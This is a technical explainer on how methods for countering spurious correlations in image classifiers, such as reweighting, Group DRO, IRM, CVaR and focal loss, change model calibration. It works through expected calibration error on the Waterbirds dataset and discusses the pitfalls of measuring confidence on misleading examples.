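# How training against spurious correlations changes the calibration of image classifiers

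## Calibration, misleading context and the training methods compared

An image classifier gives a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters whenever somebody acts on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should fall back on its other sensors when its camera network is unsure, and a diagnostic system that should pass the case to a doctor when it is unsure.

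Classifiers also rely on context, such as the scenery behind an object, which is sometimes misleading. Researchers have proposed many training methods that reduce this reliance, mostly to improve accuracy on images with misleading context. Higher accuracy on these images does not by itself show that the models' confidence scores are trustworthy.

### Confidence and calibration error

The last layer of a neural network computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by dividing $\exp(z_k)$ by the sum of all the exponentials. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the true label. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

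$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check this directly, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way out is to sort the $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence, and to compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by bin size:

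$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions from a classifier with many labels, and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

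The ECE is 0.115. The model is underconfident in the lowest occupied bin and overconfident in the other two, and these errors add up instead of cancelling because the formula takes absolute values. The difference between overall average confidence (0.735) and overall accuracy (0.64) is only 0.095. With two labels, confidence in the predicted label cannot fall below 0.5, so the bins below that value are empty.

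A second measure often appears beside ECE. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. It is the same quantity as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers minimise in training, and in expectation it is lowest only when the model reports the true probabilities. It responds to accuracy and confidence together, whereas ECE looks only at the match between them. (ECE has weaknesses of its own, some of them serious for rare images.)

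Image classifiers can be poorly calibrated even without training against spurious correlations. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large one was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

### Waterbirds, a dataset with a misleading background

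A spurious cue is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but need not do so later. The standard test case for images comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set they put 95% of each kind on its matching background, which gives four groups, one for each combination of bird and background:

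| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some later papers swap the two kinds of bird in these counts, including *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The counts here match the original paper, which gives the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land.

In training, 98.4% of the land pictures show landbirds and 85.2% of the water pictures show waterbirds. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. A classifier that looked only at the background and reported exactly the training probabilities would be right on 95% of the training images, with an ECE of zero. On the test set, it would get half of each kind of bird wrong, and would label every waterbird on land a landbird with 98.4% confidence. Its average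 confidence would still be about 92%, so its ECE would rise to about 0.42.

Real networks do better than this caricature, but they do rely on the background, for two reasons. First, ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. The background contradicts the label in only 240 of the 4,795 images, so a rule that fails on that 5% adds little to the average loss. Second, backgrounds are easy to learn. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias, meaning that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the ones that are simplest to fit, such as textures and colour casts.

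A large network can memorise the 240 exceptions. Idrissi and colleagues show this in a small artificial problem with one reliable feature, one spurious feature on a larger scale (so that the model learns it faster) and 1,200 features of pure noise. Although the reliable feature alone would separate the classes almost without error, the ERM model used the spurious feature for the majority and the noise to memorise the minority examples one by one. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds. A network with standard settings classified every training image correctly, including those from rare groups, and 97.3% of test images, but only 60.0% of those in its worst test group.

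A network trained on birds with misleading backgrounds still learns what birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the match became more frequent. When they tested the same three networks on birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy stayed close to 94%. The errors therefore come more from the weight the final layer gives to the background than from poorly learned bird features.

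These figures are worst-group accuracies, the standard measure in this field. Each is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each group. Average accuracy on Waterbirds usually weights the groups by their share of the training set, so the same model can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with plain ERM by trying 50 combinations of training settings and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) point out in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that three species labelled as waterbirds in the dataset are really landbirds. Correcting the labels raised the worst-group accuracy of one robust method from 90.6% to 94.1%.

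### The training methods and their losses

Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, set the main methods side by side. In what follows, $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one example and $n$ is the number of training examples. Each objective may also carry a regularisation term, a penalty that holds the model back from fitting the training set too closely; the formulas leave it out. ERM is the plain average:

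$$L_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

**Reweighting** multiplies the loss of each example by a number that grows as its kind gets rarer. Let $w_i$ be the share of training examples that have the same label as example $i$:

$$L_{\text{reweight}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\ell(f(x_i), y_i)}{w_i^{\alpha}}$$

The standard version has $\alpha = 1$, and $\alpha = 0$ gives back ERM. **Undersampling**, as Madras and Zemel use the word, leaves the losses alone and changes the draw. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) uses a fresh list $I$ of $n$ examples, picked with probability proportional to $1/w_i^{\alpha}$:

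$$L_{\text{undersample}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in I} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Averaged over many draws, the two objectives are equal up to a constant factor, although training can behave differently under them. Other authors use "undersampling" for a harsher method. Idrissi and colleagues, who call their version subsampling, discard examples once, before training, until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 images on Waterbirds.

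Both methods can also weight by environment, a part of the training data that the method treats as a unit. $w_i$ is then the share of the training data in the example's environment, instead of the share with its label. For Waterbirds, Madras and Zemel use the four groups as environments. Weighting by label makes each waterbird count 3.3 times as much as a landbird, but waterbirds on water still outnumber those on land by 19 to 1. Weighting by group makes a waterbird on land count 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and removes the link between bird and background from the weighted data.

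**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average with a maximum. Let $\ell_c(f)$ be the average loss in environment $c$, and $n_c$ the number of examples in it:

$$L_{\text{GDRO}} = \max_{c} \left\{ \ell_c(f) + \frac{K}{\sqrt{n_c}} \right\}$$

In practice the algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high loss during training, and scales model updates by these weights. The second term is the group-size adjustment. Small groups are easier to memorise, so a low training loss on them is weaker evidence of a low test loss. To account for this, the adjustment adds a penalty to each group's loss that is smaller for larger groups. With $K = 2$, which did best on validation data for Sagawa and colleagues, the penalty is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The algorithm therefore keeps emphasising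 the small group until its training loss is well below that of the large one. In their experiments the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Group DRO needs strong regularisation to work well. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so the worst group's loss is as low as the average and Group DRO has little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used a penalty on large network weights 10,000 times the usual strength, which prevented any model from fitting every training image. ERM then fit the rare group poorly and reached 21.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 84.6% for Group DRO without the adjustment.

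**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM)** starts from a different idea. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows and camels from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, in the other 90%. The link between cow and grass varies from place to place, while the link between cow and cow shape presumably does not, and a learner that keeps the two sets apart can exploit this. Formally, they look for a representation of the image on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. That is a two-level problem, since checking each environment means solving an optimisation inside the main one, so they propose a practical version called IRMv1:

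$$L_{\text{IRMv1}} = \sum_{c} \left[ \ell_c(f) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} \, \ell_c(w \cdot f) \right\|^2 \right]$$

$f$ is the model's output before it becomes a probability, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. The gradient measures how the loss in environment $c$ would change if $w$ scaled all the outputs up or down slightly. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes the model towards outputs for which the gradient is zero in all environments at once. (Madras and Zemel write the penalty without the square.) When they use IRM on Waterbirds, each of their four environments contains a single label, whereas each country in the cows and camels example has both animals.

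Researchers disagree about how different these three approaches are. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model with the lowest worst-environment loss is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. They conclude that methods like Group DRO amount to reweighting and cannot discover an invariant rule. Sagawa and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the equivalence, because a stationary point need not be a minimum. They construct a two-example problem with a non-convex loss in which no choice of weights leads to the Group DRO solution. Experiments have not settled the question. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 91.4% worst-group accuracy with Group DRO and 88.0% with group weights, while Idrissi and colleagues got 87.1% and 87.6%, a difference well within their error bars.

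The last two methods do without environments and go by the losses themselves. **CVaR**, or conditional value at risk, averages only over the fraction $p$ of examples with the highest loss at the moment:

$$L_{\text{CVaR}} = \frac{1}{pn} \sum_{i \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \quad S = \text{the } pn \text{ examples with the highest loss}$$

With $p = 1$ this is ERM again. **Focal loss** keeps every example but shrinks the loss of those the model already gets right. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the true label of example $i$, then

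$$L_{\text{focal}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -(1 - q_i)^{\gamma} \log q_i$$

At $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 2$, an example with $q_i = 0.9$ keeps 1% of its loss, and one with $q_i = 0.1$ keeps 81%. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for detectors that scan thousands of image regions, nearly all of them empty. There were so many easy empty regions that their combined loss outweighed that of the few hard ones. The loss was not designed to counter spurious cues, and researchers who use it for that purpose hope that misleading images also have high loss.

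### Side information, and what the scores leave open

The methods differ sharply in what someone has to know about the training data. The table lists each method's requirement and the worst-group accuracy that Madras and Zemel measured on Waterbirds, using the same type of network for each.

| Method | Information needed for training, beyond the images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | Labels | 60.0% |
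| Focal loss | Labels | 59.8% |
| CVaR | Labels | 64.6% |
| Reweighting by label | Labels and their frequencies | 63.9% |
| Undersampling by label | Labels and their frequencies | 66.4% |
| Reweighting by environment | Labels and the environment of each image | 76.7% |
| Undersampling by environment | Labels and the environment of each image | 85.4% |
| IRM | Labels and the environment of each image | 87.3% |
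| Group DRO | Labels and the environment of each image | 89.2% |

The methods that use environments perform much better than the others. This is not very surprising on Waterbirds, where the environments correspond exactly to the misleading cue. No method needs to know an image's environment at test time.

The middle column understates what the methods require, because training settings are usually chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which takes group labels even for methods that train without them. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Delzer and Bender add that group labels are rarely available in practice, and that validation sets often have too few minority examples to make the choice reliable.

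Accuracy depends only on which label the model gives the highest probability, so a model that gives the correct bird a probability of 0.51 scores the same as one that gives it 0.99. Group DRO reduces the error rate in the worst group from 40% to 11%, but it might make the remaining errors with a confidence of 0.55 or 0.99, and that difference matters to anyone relying on the model. The main results of Sagawa and colleagues and of Idrissi and colleagues are accuracies, so finding out how these methods affect calibration requires a study that measured it or new measurements on the trained models.

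## How each training method should change confidence

We can partly predict how each training method should change confidence from its loss alone, by working out what probabilities a model would output if it had unlimited training data and reached the lowest possible loss. Real networks differ from this ideal, sometimes so much that little of the prediction holds, but the ideal case still shows whether each loss tends to raise or lower confidence.

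Start with ordinary training. Take all the images that look the same to the model, and let $p$ be the share of them that show a waterbird. If the model gives each of them a probability $q$ of being a waterbird, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

$$-p \log q - (1-p) \log(1-q)$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is zero only at $q = p$, so the model's best prediction is the true share. A loss with this property is called proper. An ideal ERM model is therefore calibrated on data like its training set, whatever features it uses.

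For example, ERM trains the background-only classifier for Waterbirds to assign a probability of 0.98 to "landbird" on land and 0.85 to "waterbird" on water. These probabilities are calibrated for the mix of images in the training set. On a test set with the four groups in equal numbers, each prediction is right only half the time, so the ECE is 0.42.

### Reweighting and undersampling

Reweighting changes the mix. If the loss of each waterbird counts $a$ times and that of each landbird $b$ times, the best report satisfies

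$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{a}{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ideal model is now calibrated for the reweighted data, but not for the original data unless $a = b$. The weights add $\log(a/b)$ to its log-odds, the scale used for logits.

Group weights give each waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird there, which exactly cancels the landbirds' majority. They also balance the two kinds of bird on water, so the background-only model gives a probability of 0.5 for every image. It is perfectly calibrated on the equal test set but badly underconfident on the training mix, where it is right 95% of the time at 50% confidence if a slight leaning towards the usual bird for each background breaks the ties. The dataset's own test set has a third mix, in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water but the two kinds are not equally common. On that set, the calibrated probability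 of a landbird on either background is the share of landbirds in the whole set.

Weighting by label raises the ECE on the equal test set from 0.42 to 0.45. This is because the factor of 3.3 for waterbirds lowers confidence on land backgrounds from 0.98 to 0.95 but raises it on water backgrounds from 0.85 to 0.95.

The exponent $\alpha$ multiplies the shift in log-odds. Madras and Zemel tuned it between 0 and 2 and often found values other than 1 useful. The choice strongly affects calibration. With group weights and $\alpha = 0.5$, the background-only model still assigns a probability of 0.89 to "landbird" on land. With $\alpha = 2$, the correction goes too far, and the model assigns 0.98 to "waterbird" on land.

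If a model also uses the bird itself, group weights change its confidence only where it is unsure. Suppose that, among training images on land that look like a certain blurred photograph, 10% show waterbirds. An ERM model assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.10. Group weights multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 62, which raises the probability to 0.87. If every image that looks like the photograph shows a landbird, $p$ is zero and no weight can change it.

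Anyone who knows the weights can reverse the shift by subtracting $\log(a/b)$ from the logit. This is easy for label weights, but group weights shift the logit by +4.1 on land and −1.7 on water, so reversing the shift requires knowing the background in each test image. Undersampling has the same ideal solution as reweighting, because the two objectives agree on average.

### Group DRO and CVaR

Sagawa and colleagues define group DRO as training the model to have a low loss on the worst possible mixture of the groups, rather than on a mixture with weights fixed in advance. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture for a given model consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. This is why the formula contains a maximum.

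Suppose the model can assign any probability to each set of images it cannot tell apart. Group DRO is then a convex problem, and a standard minimax argument shows that its solution also minimizes ordinary cross-entropy on some mixture of the groups. This is the mixture whose labels are hardest to predict from the information available to the model. Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the model is calibrated on that mixture. For the background-only model, the hardest mixtures are those in which both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, so the model again reports 0.5.

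The two methods produce different confidence when one group is harder than another. Suppose the groups are waterbirds and landbirds, and a model can detect only webbed feet, which are visible in 60% of waterbird photographs and no landbird photographs. When the feet are visible, the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 1. When they are not, a model trained with equal group weights gives it 0.29. The average loss is then 0.50 over all waterbirds and 0.34 over all landbirds. Group DRO raises the 0.29 to 0.35, which makes both average losses 0.42. The new probability is correct only in a population with 57% waterbirds.

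The group-size adjustment changes the target confidence again. With $K = 2$ and the Waterbirds group sizes, the background-only model should assign "waterbird" a probability of 0.56 on land, so it should predict the rare group's label there. On water, any probability between about 0.45 and 0.50 gives the same worst-group loss, so the loss no longer determines a single value. Even in the ideal case, then, Group DRO does not guarantee calibration for groups outside the worst-case mixture.

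CVaR works similarly, except that the worst case is a fraction of individual examples rather than a mixture of groups. With two labels, a model that always answers 0.5 has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693, on every example, so the best achievable CVaR loss is never higher than that. The background-only ERM model has an average loss of about 2.4 on its worst 5% of training images, so its CVaR loss at that fraction is much higher than that of a model that always answers 0.5.

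How far CVaR pulls outputs towards 0.5 depends on the fraction of examples it trains on. With the worst half of Waterbirds, the background-only model should output 0.95 on land and 0.85 on water, almost the same as under ERM. With the worst fifth, it should output 0.75 on both. With the worst tenth or less, it should output 0.5 on both, because the 240 exceptions make up half of the worst tenth. CVaR should not pull a model's outputs to 0.5 if the model recognises the birds well enough to keep the loss on its hardest examples below 0.693, the loss at an output of 0.5.

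### Invariant risk minimisation

The IRMv1 penalty looks at a single number per environment. Let $o$ be the model's logit for "waterbird" in a two-label problem, $\sigma(o)$ the probability it stands for, and $y$ the label, 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Multiply the logit by $w$ and differentiate the cross-entropy at $w = 1$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w} \, \ell_c(w \cdot o) \Big|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\, o \, (\sigma(o) - y) \,\bigr]$$

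The penalty is the square of this average, so it is zero when rescaling the logits would not help. With more than two labels, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) multiplies all the logits by the same $w$.

The IRMv1 penalty is closely related to temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident networks. Temperature scaling divides a trained model's logits by one number $T$, often chosen to minimise the NLL on held-out data. The scale $w$ is $1/T$, so IRMv1 in effect penalises the model if its logits still need rescaling in any training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues hold $w$ at 1 because the model could otherwise shrink the logits and enlarge $w$ to compensate, which would drive the penalty to zero without changing any predictions.

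In the cow and camel example, suppose cows stand on grass and camels on sand 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. A background-only model trained on both countries together gives 0.85 confidence. Its logits are too large for the first country and too small for the second, and the only symmetrical answer that incurs no penalty in either country is 0.5. The penalty therefore discourages reliance on a cue whose strength varies.

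As a test of calibration, however, the condition is weak. A calibrated model needs $\sigma(o)$ to match the frequency of the label at every value of $o$, whereas the penalty checks one average, in which errors can cancel. Take an environment where half of the predictions have 70% confidence and are right 57% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 95% of the time. The overconfidence and the underconfidence offset each other almost exactly in the formula, and the penalty is practically zero at an ECE of 0.09. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failures of IRMv1 to this gap between the average and the full condition. (The full condition, calibration in every environment, amounts to the original aim of IRM, as Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, show.)

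Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, built an example where the gap does real damage. Their model sees two yes-or-no features, which stand for shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, colour 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. They compare three ideal solutions, all of which predict the same label for every image and so have the same accuracy. Only the confidence differs. Their outputs, converted to probabilities, are as follows, along with the ECE that results in a new environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time:

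| Solution | Confidence when colour agrees with shape | Confidence when it disagrees | ECE in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Original IRM | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Scale condition only | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

In one case constructed by Kamath and colleagues, the solution that meets the scale condition uses colour more than the ERM solution does, and its confidence is further off. In another of their cases, the scale condition leads to the right answer. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports that in experiments on digits with misleading colours, a larger IRMv1 penalty was associated with better calibration in the new environment.

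Waterbirds is an odd fit here because a model fully calibrated within a single-label environment would predict that label with certainty. For the background-only model, the penalty is zero only when the logit is zero, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.5.

### Focal loss

Focal loss is the only one of these methods that changes the correct answer for a fixed set of data. With two labels and $\gamma = 1$, the average loss on identical-looking images is

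$$-p \, (1-q) \log q - (1-p) \, q \log(1-q)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\dfrac{q}{1-q} - \log(1-q)}{\dfrac{1-q}{q} - \log q}$$

When the true probability is 0.9, the left side is 9, and the two sides are equal at $q \approx 0.77$. The ideal model therefore assigns a probability of 0.77 to something that is true 90% of the time. This probability falls to 0.69 at $\gamma = 2$ and about 0.65 at $\gamma = 3$.

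Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved the general facts. Focal loss is not proper for any $\gamma$ above zero. Its ideal model still ranks the labels correctly, so accuracy does not suffer. With two labels it is always underconfident, except at exact ties and at certainty. With many labels it can be overconfident when even the top label is improbable, but never when the top label has a reported probability above 0.5. They also give a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the reported ones, with nothing to tune. Each true probability is proportional to $h(q_k)$, where $q_k$ is the reported probability of label $k$ and

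$$h(v) = \frac{v}{(1-v)^\gamma - \gamma (1-v)^{\gamma-1} v \log v}$$

On Waterbirds, focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ lowers the background-only model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.82 and from 0.85 to 0.66. The model relies on the background as much as before and predicts the same labels, yet its ECE on the equal test set falls from 0.42 to 0.24. A lower ECE on misleading images is therefore not evidence that a model has stopped using the misleading cue.

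| Training loss | Landbird on land | Waterbird on water | ECE, training mix | ECE, equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Reweighting by label | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting by group; Group DRO without adjustment; IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

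No row can do well in both of the last two columns, because a model that cannot detect the bird has to give the same answer in both datasets, and the right answers differ. A model can do well in both only by making better use of the bird itself.

### Networks that fit every training image

The derivations so far assume that the model cannot distinguish some images with different labels. A large network can distinguish every training image from the others. Each set of indistinguishable images then contains only one image, so $p$ is 0 or 1 and reweighting cannot change it. A network that classifies all its training images correctly with near-certainty is calibrated on the training set under any weighting, but this does not show whether it is calibrated on new images.

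Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much the weights still matter. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. This effect disappeared after enough passes through the data, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The 82% figure comes from majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs.

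The reason lies in the shape of cross-entropy. Once a network separates the training data, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits. Call the log-odds of an example's true label its margin $m$. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $c$ turns it into

$$c \, e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log c)}$$

A weight of 62 therefore gives an example only 4.1 units of extra margin. Margins grow without limit, so this fixed addition matters less and less. For linear models, the boundary ends up where it leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a formal theory of how the effect of the weights fades.

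Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) restored part of the effect of loss weights, as did batch normalisation, a layer that rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing images from one class also had a lasting effect where loss weights had none, because the network cannot fit images it is never trained on. Undersampling that draws a new set of images every epoch falls in between, because over many epochs the network still trains on nearly all of the images.

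Stopping training early also works. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that reweighted networks got worse during training on several datasets, and they used the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. For Group DRO, early stopping is an alternative to the very strong weight penalty. Sagawa and colleagues reached 86.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with early-stopped Group DRO, compared with 6.7% for ERM stopped equally early.

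Weight penalties and early stopping also change confidence on their own. A strong weight penalty keeps the logits small, and stopping training early leaves them less time to grow. If an experiment compares a heavily regularised Group DRO model with a lightly regularised ERM model, a difference in ECE may come more from the regularisation than from the loss.

In such networks, IRMv1 can favour either very low or very high confidence. When every training image is classified correctly, the quantity inside the penalty is the average of $m \, \sigma(-m)$, which is zero at a margin of zero, largest when the true label has a probability of about 0.78, and close to zero again when the model is nearly certain. A strong penalty can therefore hold predicted probabilities near 0.5 early in training, but a network that gets past the peak can satisfy the penalty by memorising every training image. Qiao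 and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, find that IRM and Group DRO resist fitting mislabelled examples during training, which helps in synthetic problems. On real datasets, they found no clear advantage over ERM for either method.

### Why an improper loss often calibrates better

Focal loss worsens calibration in theory but often improves it in practice, because large networks trained with cross-entropy are already overconfident. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked a 50-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-category relative of CIFAR-100. Late in training, its average NLL on test images began to rise. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, on which the network grew more confident in its wrong predictions.

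Focal loss slows this process. In the last layer, its gradient for an example equals the cross-entropy gradient times a factor that depends on the probability of the true label. With $\gamma = 3$ and a probability of 0.9, that factor is about 0.004, so the example does very little to raise the network's confidence further. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that when every training image has one definite label, focal loss is still lowest when the network is completely certain. In a large network, focal loss changes how quickly training approaches that certainty.

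Some of their results follow, with ECE in percent. The best temperature is the $T$ that gives the lowest ECE on validation data. A value above 1 indicates an overconfident model, and a value below 1 an underconfident one.

| Dataset | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss ($\gamma = 3$) | Best temperature, cross-entropy | Best temperature, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 17.52 | 5.13 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
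| CIFAR-10 (images) | 4.35 | 1.48 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images) | 15.32 | 1.87 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 17.92 | 8.67 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (text) | 7.37 | 16.05 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the last row, which covers film reviews with two labels, focal loss more than doubled the ECE. The best temperature was 0.5, which shows that the model's confidence had become far too low.

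Charoenphakdee and colleagues also found that cross-entropy gave better calibration than focal loss on most of 30 datasets. On CIFAR-10, the best $\gamma$ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one, and it rose to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the training data. The more a network overfits, the more underconfidence is needed to offset the resulting overconfidence. Their recovery formula brought the ECE close to zero on artificial data, where the network had learned the ideal focal solution, but it made the calibration of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 worse because it removed underconfidence that was offsetting the network's overconfidence.

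Komisarenko and Kull (2024) prove in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed step that raises confidence. They also show that this step closely resembles temperature scaling with $T$ below 1, about 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual values of $\gamma$. The model's raw outputs come before the step, so they are underconfident by about that much. Networks trained with cross-entropy are typically overconfident and need a temperature of 2 to 2.5. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so the underconfidence from focal loss roughly offsets this overconfidence. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell from 1.72 with cross-entropy to 1.13 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.77 at $\gamma = 3$ and 0.44 at $\gamma = 7$. The two errors therefore cancel somewhere between $\gamma = 1$ and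 $\gamma = 3$, and the model is underconfident at higher values.

This cancellation is hard to achieve when the background is misleading, because the discount that focal loss applies depends only on the model's predicted probabilities, while overconfidence differs between groups. In the strongly regularised Group DRO model of Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. A value of $\gamma$ large enough to correct overconfidence in the smallest group would make the model's confidence much too low in the largest.

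## What ECE can and cannot show on misleading examples

To check these predictions, researchers must measure confidence on images whose context misleads, and ECE is not well suited to this. They use the true labels to select these images, which are usually few and often show a rare object. Any of these factors can change ECE more than a change of training method does.

### Picking examples by their label

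Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time, and a model always predicts the label the cue suggests, with confidence 0.9. The model is perfectly calibrated over all images. Selecting the images on which the cue misleads requires the true labels, and because the model always follows the cue, these are exactly the images it gets wrong. Its accuracy on them is 0 and its confidence is still 0.9, so its ECE is 0.9.

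The background-only classifier for Waterbirds has the same problem. These are its values on the training images:

| Images | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Land backgrounds | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Water backgrounds | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |
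| Landbirds on water | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

ECE can fairly be computed separately for each background, because the background is visible without the label. Computing it within each group is a problem because all examples in a group share one label, so only certainty counts as calibrated. Pooling the two misleading groups does not solve this, because every bird on land is then a waterbird and a model that relies on the background is wrong every time.

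A better model can fail this test by being underconfident rather than overconfident. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a model uses both the cue and the object's shape. The shape indicates the right label 95% of the time, independently of the cue. When the two disagree, the model should predict the label the shape indicates, with a confidence of 0.68. On the misleading set, the shape still indicates the right label 95% of the time, so the model classifies 95% of the examples correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.68 on each. Its ECE there is 0.36, mostly from underconfidence, although every probability it outputs is correct.

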